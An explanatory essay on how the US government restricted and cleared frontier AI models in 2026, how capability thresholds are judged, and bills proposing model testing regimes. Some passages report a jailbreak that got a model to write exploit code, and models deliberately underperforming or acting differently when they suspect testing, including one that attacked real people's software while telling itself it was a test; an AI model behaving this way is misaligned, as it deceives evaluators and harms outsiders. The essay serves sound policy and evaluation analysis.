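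It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user gets answers but never receives the model's weights. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of software was not an export if they didn't transfer the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. But engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from its executable version, and export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

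### What the government knew about Fable 5

Officials acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and an investor in the company. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

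Anthropic disputed this, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the government's action.

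The dispute was about how serious a jailbreak must be before the government withdraws a product that hundreds of millions of people can use. Nobody disputed that the underlying model was dangerous. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic pointed out that no agreed standard existed for that decision. It proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic proposed them during a dispute that they would have helped it win.

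In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but outsiders have only the two parties' accounts of what CAISI found. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) cites news reports that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

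Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy do review export license applications, so Commerce could block the models worldwide with less consultation than it would normally need to license a single export.

### How the models came back

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. More than 100 companies and institutions could use Mythos 5 again, DW reported. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. The approved users operate or defend critical infrastructure and can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, which helps explain this order.

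The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days offline. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

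Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Nobody outside the negotiations knows which of these steps the government required. Fortune (2026) had reported the same uncertainty about Mythos 5's partial clearance. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Both are jobs of a test-and-approve agency, which the executive order had not created.

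### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On June 24, Lutnick discussed its new model, GPT-5.6, with chief executive Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers the administration had approved, instead of to everyone as planned. OpenAI had concluded that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but the source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

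The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to a later Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. All these decisions came weeks before the White House announced that it had finished its framework for testing models, so officials may not yet have set the standard they were judging models against.

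### The August framework and later releases

On August 3 the White House said it had completed the framework on time. The tests and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House declined to publish the framework itself, which is unclassified, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained so on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

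Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Hickok acknowledges that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can't detect. A developer might also tune a model to score just below a published threshold, much as Volkswagen tuned its cars to a published driving pattern. These are reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the passing score, but not to hide how a developer enters the process, how long each step takes or what makes a company a trusted partner.

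The little that is known about later releases doesn't show a consistent procedure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). When OpenAI announced that Astra was a Critical model, it did not mention government clearance or any finding by the NSA director. Anthropic, by contrast, limited Mythos 5.1 to American organizations and said it was coordinating with the government to expand access.

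Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the British testing institute. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model" and that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

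If the official described the policy accurately, the government expects to test every frontier model, whether or not the NSA director has found it to be covered. Testing American models first gives US agencies time to fix their own systems, but it also delays a second, independent check. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in April, and such public evidence matters more if CAISI no longer publishes its own.

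### Six companies promise to hire auditors

On September 29, after a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside organizations, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behavior and to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent hacking. They also agreed to outside assessments and to reviews by an independent board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

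According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the commitment had no dates until December 3, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on the following deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
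| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Companies have to hire the auditors a month before the internal standards are due, and nothing specifies when an audit must be finished. The deadlines don't give an auditor any power to delay a release. Each company will choose its own auditor, as a toaster maker chooses its laboratory, but a toaster maker can't get a UL listing by meeting a standard it wrote itself.

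### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the government now has a de facto licensing system. In his view, several steps together let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though no single step created the system. The order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

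The administration maintains that participation is voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the government as inviting developers to take part rather than compelling them. No published rule requires a developer to apply for permission. According to Axios' source, OpenAI was working with officials on the GPT-5.6 release before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain why OpenAI cooperated.

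But Kessler's testimony supports Conner. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. A request backed by that warning is hard to refuse, even if the legal power behind it is doubtful. A developer could challenge the government in court, but its model might be out of date by the time it won.

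A license also protects the company that holds it, so "licensing" is too generous a word for a system in which the government can reverse its clearance by sending another letter. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, yet Commerce blocked the model three days after it went on sale.

Conner also worries about political favoritism. An administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company it dislikes. The Pentagon has been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two are fighting over this in court. There is no proof that this dispute influenced the June 12 letter, but officials explained so little that the suspicion is hard to dispel. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that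 presidents may sometimes need to restrict a model. He wants Congress to require disclosure and allow courts to review such decisions.

Mingyan Liu raises a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that independent research centers assess the government's standards and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

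Other regulators also combine those two jobs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes detailed reactor rules and then applies them. But Congress set the broad standard the commission works under, companies and the public can read its rules, and a losing party can go to court. If the NSA chose a poor benchmark, the same office would judge each model by it, and its findings could look consistent but all be wrong.

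The table compares the decisions of June and July with the FDA's procedure for a new drug.

| | New drug at the FDA | Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Forbids sale without approval | Export control law, which Commerce applied in a new way to the Anthropic models; none cited for GPT-5.6 |
| Criteria | Public laws, rules and guidance | None published |
| Reasons | The agency explains a refusal to the company | The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the danger |
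| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal appeals court | No procedure in the executive order; a customer sued over the Anthropic letter |
| After a yes | The agency normally needs notice and a hearing to withdraw approval | The government could restrict the model again by letter |

The FDA's procedure took decades to develop, and the government had only a few weeks to respond to Mythos. Urgency could justify acting before the criteria were ready, but officials could still have explained afterward what they had found. A developer who disagrees with the officials gets no help from the executive order, which creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The letter to Anthropic at least cited a statute, so the customer who sued could argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers. OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal, because officials had only made a request.

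## Is crossing a capability line a measurement or a judgment?

In June 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 had not crossed the company's risk threshold. Federal officials reportedly held the model back anyway, because they thought its abilities were close to those of Mythos. The two sides could have agreed on every test score and still disagreed about whether the model was too dangerous to release. A test score is a measurement, but deciding that a model has crossed a capability line also requires judging whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

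### How the cost of a mistake affects a finding

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that all scientists make value judgments, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner held that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone checking whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand far more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

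The 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance, which mattered so much in the glyphosate dispute, is a choice of this kind. A researcher who uses it accepts a 1 in 20 chance of reporting an effect when there is none. According to a statistics textbook Rudner quotes, the usual cutoffs became established without a rigid theoretical justification. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever explicitly asked themselves that question.

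Rudner thought scientists should weigh these consequences consciously, though he didn't claim they always do. His reason was that a scientist who makes value judgments without noticing them is less objective than one who states them.

### One test result, two findings

Suppose a capability line is a 50 percent success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and testers estimate that a model succeeds 46 percent of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The standard error is the typical amount by which luck would make such an estimate miss the true rate. The line is one standard error above the estimate, so there is about a 16 percent chance that the model's true rate is above the line.

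The testers can make two mistakes. A false alarm means declaring a crossing that has not happened, which might lead to needless safeguards and a delayed release. A missed crossing means clearing a model that is over the line. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed crossing costs *C* units, and *p* is the chance that the model is over the line, declaring a crossing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Not declaring one has an expected cost of *p* × *C*. Declaring a crossing is therefore the better choice whenever

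*p* > 1 / (1 + *C*).

| Cost of a missed crossing | Expected cost of declaring a crossing | Expected cost of not declaring one | Declare if the chance exceeds | Finding at 16 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 0.84 | 0.16 | 50% | Not crossed |
| 10 times a false alarm | 0.84 | 1.6 | 9% (1 in 11) | Crossed |

The same measurement therefore supports opposite findings without any error in arithmetic. The finding changes when a missed crossing is a little over five times as bad as a false alarm.

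More testing can settle some of these disputes. A standard error of 4 points corresponds to about 155 independent attempts, and halving it would take about 620. If the estimate stayed at 46 percent, the chance that the model was over the line would fall to about 2 percent. Declaring a crossing would then be justified only if missing a real one were more than 40 times as bad as a false alarm, and fewer people would believe that. But if the model's true rate is very close to 50 percent, even many attempts may not settle the question.

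### Could testers just report a probability?

Testers could report the 16 percent and let someone else decide what to do. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed this division of labor in reply to Rudner. Suppose a scientist is checking whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs more certainty than a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, so if the scientist simply accepts or rejects the batch, the verdict will suit one and not the other. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for anyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the probability that the batch is free of live virus.

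The argument fits AI well because people use the same finding for many decisions. A 16 percent chance that a model is over the line might justify monitoring its users more closely but not halting its development. AISI, the British testing institute, did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview. It reported how often the model completed a simulated attack, but the institute did not rule on whether the model was too dangerous.

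Rudner had already considered this proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 16 percent has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 16 percent. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view depends on a satisfactory theory of how evidence yields probabilities. This is a problem in the example because the figure of 16 percent assumes that the testers had no reason beforehand to expect one success rate rather than another. If a smaller model from the same developer had already scored 60 percent, they should raise the figure, but they would have to judge by how much.

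Douglas makes a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists risk error long before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. Her best example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical, in which researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and looked for liver tumors in the females. Pathologists have examined the same slides at least three times: for the original study, for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumors each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote.

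A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to needlessly strict rules, while counting none will make it look safer than it is and may expose the public to harm. The 1990 reading led the state of Maine to relax its rules. Hiding the rats' doses from the pathologists would normally reduce this problem, but the higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so an expert could recognize those slides. By the time a policymaker sees the final count, it is too late to weigh these choices.

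AI testers must make similar choices, such as whether to count an attack that gets most of the way as a success and whether to discard an attempt in which the software crashed. In the example, the model succeeded in about 71 of 155 attempts. If the testers reclassified seven borderline failures as successes, its score would rise from 46 to just over 50 percent.

In Douglas's account, values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't serve as evidence. A developer's wish to sell a model is no reason to think it is safe. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She argues that, for practical reasons, they can't avoid value judgments.

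Jeffrey's proposal is still a good rule for testers. A published probability lets readers judge for themselves how much each kind of error would matter, which a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" does not. Because of Douglas's objection, testers should also publish how they handled borderline cases.

### Questions that testing can't answer

Some questions about danger have a factual answer that nobody can find by experiment. Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) calls such questions trans-scientific. He asked whether a small dose of radiation, about 150 millirems, increases mutations in mice by half a percent, as experiments at high doses suggest it might. Researchers would need about 8 billion mice to find out directly with 95 percent confidence, and 195 million with 60 percent confidence.

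Weinberg, a physicist who worked on nuclear reactors, also considered a catastrophic reactor accident with an estimated chance of 1 in 10 million per year. Engineers could check that figure only by running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. He thought scientists had a duty to say where their knowledge ended, and complained that both sides in the debate over low-level radiation had not. For questions beyond that point, he favored public debate and formal hearings in which opponents could cross-examine the experts.

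A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed together questions science may be inherently unable to answer and questions it may only be unable to answer yet. The difference matters for AI. Nobody can ethically ask thousands of novices to try to make a real pathogen with a model's help. But researchers could give two models the same budget and compare how many software flaws they find, and they should not treat that experiment as impossible just because they haven't paid for it.

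Many capability lines depend on questions that are at least partly trans-scientific, meaning they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them. One example is whether a model would substantially help someone make a weapon. Testers can answer only easier questions, such as how well the model does on a written virology exam.

### Separating the tasks without separating the agencies

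In the early 1980s, after disputes over substances such as saccharin and formaldehyde, Congress asked for a study of how federal agencies judge risks to health. The National Research Council published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book. The Red Book defines risk assessment as using the facts to estimate a hazard's health effects, and risk management as choosing what to do about the hazard, which also involves considering engineering, cost and politics.

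The Red Book divides an assessment into four steps. Scientists ask whether a substance can cause a given harm, how the chance of harm changes with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter. They then describe the overall risk and how uncertain it is. IARC's classification of glyphosate covered only the first step, which is also the focus of AI capability tests.

The Red Book recommended that agencies keep assessment and management clearly distinct, but it rejected proposals to move assessment into a separate organization. It found no clear evidence that one structure worked better than another. The main problem it saw was a lack of data, which reorganization would not fix, and it expected a separate body to respond more slowly to regulators' needs. It recommended that agencies put each assessment in writing, explain their choices and have independent scientists review important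 assessments. By this standard, the FDA may both assess a drug and decide whether to approve it, provided that readers can tell the assessment from the decision.

The committee also thought that assessment involved value judgments. When the data don't settle a question, such as whether a chemical that causes cancer at high doses also does so at low ones, scientists have to choose among several plausible inferences. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that the government make them in advance, in "inference guidelines." The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) warns that if the choices were left open, individual assessors would make them at their own discretion, or managers who already favored or opposed regulation would influence the answer.

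### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error in the example measures only the chance variation from a limited number of attempts. AI testers usually face larger uncertainties, and repeating the same test does not reduce them.

The test may differ from the real world. AISI, for example, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network with no defenders. A score from such a test may overstate the danger from a model working alone, and it may understate the danger from a skilled criminal who uses the model and takes over when it gets stuck.

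The score also depends on elicitation and the number of attempts. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI reports whether a model can take over a simulated network at least once in 16 attempts, while AISI reports the average result of single attempts. If the model in the example has an independent 46 percent chance of success on each attempt, it has a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts (1 − 0.54²). It would therefore fall below a 50 percent line with one attempt but well above it with two. A line that doesn't specify the number of attempts has the same flaw as the American airbag standard that didn't properly specify the dummy.

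Most elicitation errors understate what a model can do, because clumsy prompting can hide an ability but good prompting can't produce one the model lacks. (Extra training is less clear-cut, since it may teach the model something new.) The true rate is therefore more likely to be above the measured one than below it. If testers believed better tools would add 4 points, their estimate in the example would rise to 50 percent, and so would the chance that the model was over the line. But they can't calibrate that allowance the way NIST calibrates an instrument, because nobody has a reference model whose maximum ability is known.

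Good elicitation is also expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid AI development and soaring computing costs are straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models. A team short of money may run fewer attempts or cut off long ones, and either would make a model look safer.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. It might deliberately do badly on a capability test, much as Volkswagen's software changed the engine's behavior in the laboratory.

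A model that notices it is being tested doesn't always act differently. In an automated audit, Anthropic looked for signs inside its models that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 percent for Opus 5, an earlier model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the results for the effect.

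*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI test in which Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software used by real people outside the exercise. In simulated replays, the model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were part of the test. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behavior as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

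A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters more when it fails a capability test than when it succeeds. If a model breaks into a network, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed at the time. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may not have tried. Testers therefore have good reason to trust a success more than a failure, and to want a margin of safety before they declare a model below the line.

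### Precaution at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for earlier models, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 had it, and it called the step precautionary. In one of its tests, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. That measurement does not determine whether the help was "significant".

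OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks. The company classified the system as High for biological and chemical dangers. It defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. OpenAI, too, described its decision as precautionary.

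Both companies acted as if a missed crossing would be much worse than a false alarm. That was reasonable, because a missed crossing could contribute to many deaths, while a false alarm would mean spending more on security and refusing some biologists' legitimate questions. But neither company published a probability or said how much worse it considered a missed crossing, so outsiders can't check whether either company applies the same standard to each model. Saying "we cannot rule it out" doesn't set a standard either. Weinberg pointed out that no finite experiment can prove that something is totally harmless, so a company that does rule out a danger has only judged the remaining chance small enough to accept.

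How much a false alarm harms a company also depends on what the company must do after declaring a crossing. Anthropic and OpenAI both still released their models, with added safeguards. A finding that stopped a release would harm them far more, so they might demand stronger evidence before making it. OpenAI's later conduct is some evidence against this. In August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical line for cyberattacks, it paused some of its work before reaching a firm conclusion.

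### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

The public debate over whether Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability shows how much judgment goes into even a careful summary of test scores. Epoch AI separated finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known flaw, because people tend to confuse the two skills.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some skeptics had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April.

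The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the organizations might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on older models. In curl, a widely used program already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but its practical advantage over earlier models was unclear.

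Epoch AI also had to make the kind of choices Douglas describes. One benchmark tests whether models can exploit 898 flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of them allow the required attack. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 percent as a perfect score. It reported that any maximum of 50 percent or more would have led to similar results, a good way to show readers that this judgment did not decide the outcome.

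Whether a model is seven months ahead of a trend is a separate question from whether it has crossed a capability line. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz did not consider Mythos a break in the trend, given the time since earlier models and developers' renewed ability to build larger ones. He still thought AI had crossed a threshold at which its hacking abilities had become "quite scary". Epoch AI read the trend differently but reached a similar conclusion about the danger, expecting that wide access to such abilities would force companies to patch software much faster.

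### The case for a mechanical rule

Regulators could avoid much of this argument by choosing a number in advance and treating any model above it as over the line. The EU's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations works roughly this way. Developers can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, and officials can't easily adjust the threshold to favor or punish a particular company. A chief executive eager to release a model can't reinterpret it either. Similarly, American car makers won the right to objective standards because they need to know in advance whether they comply. Companies that faced unpublished criteria in the summer of 2026 might well prefer a crude public rule.

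But a mechanical rule still contains a value judgment, which its writers make when they choose the number. If they set it at a measured score of 50 percent, they treat a missed crossing and a false alarm as equally bad, even if they don't intend to. If they considered a missed crossing ten times worse, then with a standard error of 4 points they would have to set it at about 44.7 percent.

The number may also measure the wrong thing. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Fixed benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities more directly, but they soon become too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute has built progressively harder tests since 2023 to keep up with the models. Several benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were already near their maximum scores, so they could hardly show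 a difference.

A number can instead trigger closer study. Google DeepMind uses its alert thresholds this way, and the EU allows exceptions to its computing threshold. This keeps some of the predictability of a fixed rule while allowing for cases where the rule would give the wrong result.

The Red Book's inference guidelines suggest a way to limit the judgment that remains. Before a test begins, its sponsors could fix the number of attempts, the amount of computing, the treatment of borderline results, the allowance for weak elicitation and the relative seriousness of the two mistakes. They couldn't then tailor these choices to the score. The Red Book committee also wanted guidelines to leave room for unusual scientific evidence, and testers would need that room if, for example, they found that a model had deliberately failed. But exceptions would also let developers and officials argue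 for the answer they wanted, so the guidelines should require a published scientific reason for each one.

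## Competing proposals for who should test and who should decide

Someone needs the authority to impose guidelines like these, and in early December 2026 no American law had given anyone that authority. Three bills would do so, though they divide the four jobs differently. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, as Targeted News Service reported. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

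| Bill | Sets the line | Measures the model | Judges whether it has crossed | Acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | New regulator | Private verification organizations | New regulator | New regulator, by approving or refusing release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, who can block release |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, with no binding federal safety standard | Licensed private verification organizations | The verifiers first, then the Commerce Department | Developer at first; the government can block a dangerous model |

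### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would create a test-and-approve agency. Private organizations would evaluate an advanced model, and the developer could not release it until the agency approved.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether approval regulation, in which a regulator can both require testing and refuse permission, would suit AI. It argues that the two powers strengthen each other. The FDA can dictate how companies run trials because a company that ignores it will not get its drug approved. Companies also test more because they expect the agency to be harder to convince than their own managers. Drug makers earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next one. The AI Now Institute similarly traced the FDA's leverage to its control over market entry. These incentives would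 probably affect AI developers too, because a new model can overtake an old one within months.

Other features of drug regulation are harder to reproduce. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval. The FDA knows which companies are testing drugs, and a company can't easily hide a trial that involves hospitals and patients. Reviewers know where to look for most kinds of harm, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often such harm occurs. An unapproved drug is hard to sell widely, partly because insurers won't pay for it.

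An AI model is a much less stable product. Developers and customers can both train it further or connect it to new tools, and any of these changes may make it more dangerous. A developer that updates a model every month and offers it with four sets of tools produces 48 combinations a year. If each needed a 30-day review, this one developer would keep four teams busy. A regulator would therefore need a rule about which changes require a new approval. The FDA's rule for drug manufacturing requires approval for major changes but lets companies report minor ones once a year. A drug company usually has a good idea whether a new tablet coating will change the drug's effects, but an AI developer may not know whether an update is minor until somebody has tested it.

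The harms are also less familiar. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators may be unable to attach probabilities to some dangers and may not have thought of others. They compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

A third difficulty is that a model, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, can do damage before anyone sells it. A thief can copy its weights, and several companies' systems hacked outsiders during testing in the summer of 2026. A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented those attacks. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for a large training run or for operating a big data center.

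They don't conclude that approval regulation is impossible for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice and report the training, and the cost keeps the number of developers small. This reasoning holds for the largest new models, but not for published models that someone modifies on a few rented chips. The MONITOR Act therefore depends above all on a stable product, and would work best if developers released a few distinct models a year and kept the weights to themselves.

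### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The evaluators could follow a model as it changed from week to week, and a developer would find it harder to hide an unfavorable result. The NRC similarly stations resident inspectors at power reactors, but it rotates them because people who work beside a plant's staff for years may come to see problems as the staff do.

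The bill from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would require models to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties.

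The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much the developer puts into improving them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. None of the older regulators in this comparison limits how quickly a product may improve. A limit on inputs, such as computing power, would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on the rate of improvement would require an agreed measure of ability, which testers don't have.

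The idea of putting testers inside companies has wider support than the bill. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called "truly independent monitors" within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, although his own bill relies on private organizations for the testing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has released a framework that would also give the federal government a testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have had the Department of Energy run the tests and barred developers from deploying a model unless they took part.

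To test models itself, a government needs its own staff. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers too small for mandatory testing. The NRC charged NuScale more than four times that amount to review a single reactor design. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. But there are thousands of banks, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. The paper suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from nothing. Twenty evaluators at each of five companies would be 100 people, about the size of AISI's technical staff. That is a modest number, though hiring them would be difficult because the developers want the same people and can pay them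 more.

The weakest part of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later, in September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without the standards meant to guide that decision, much as officials did in June 2026, though with clearer legal authority.

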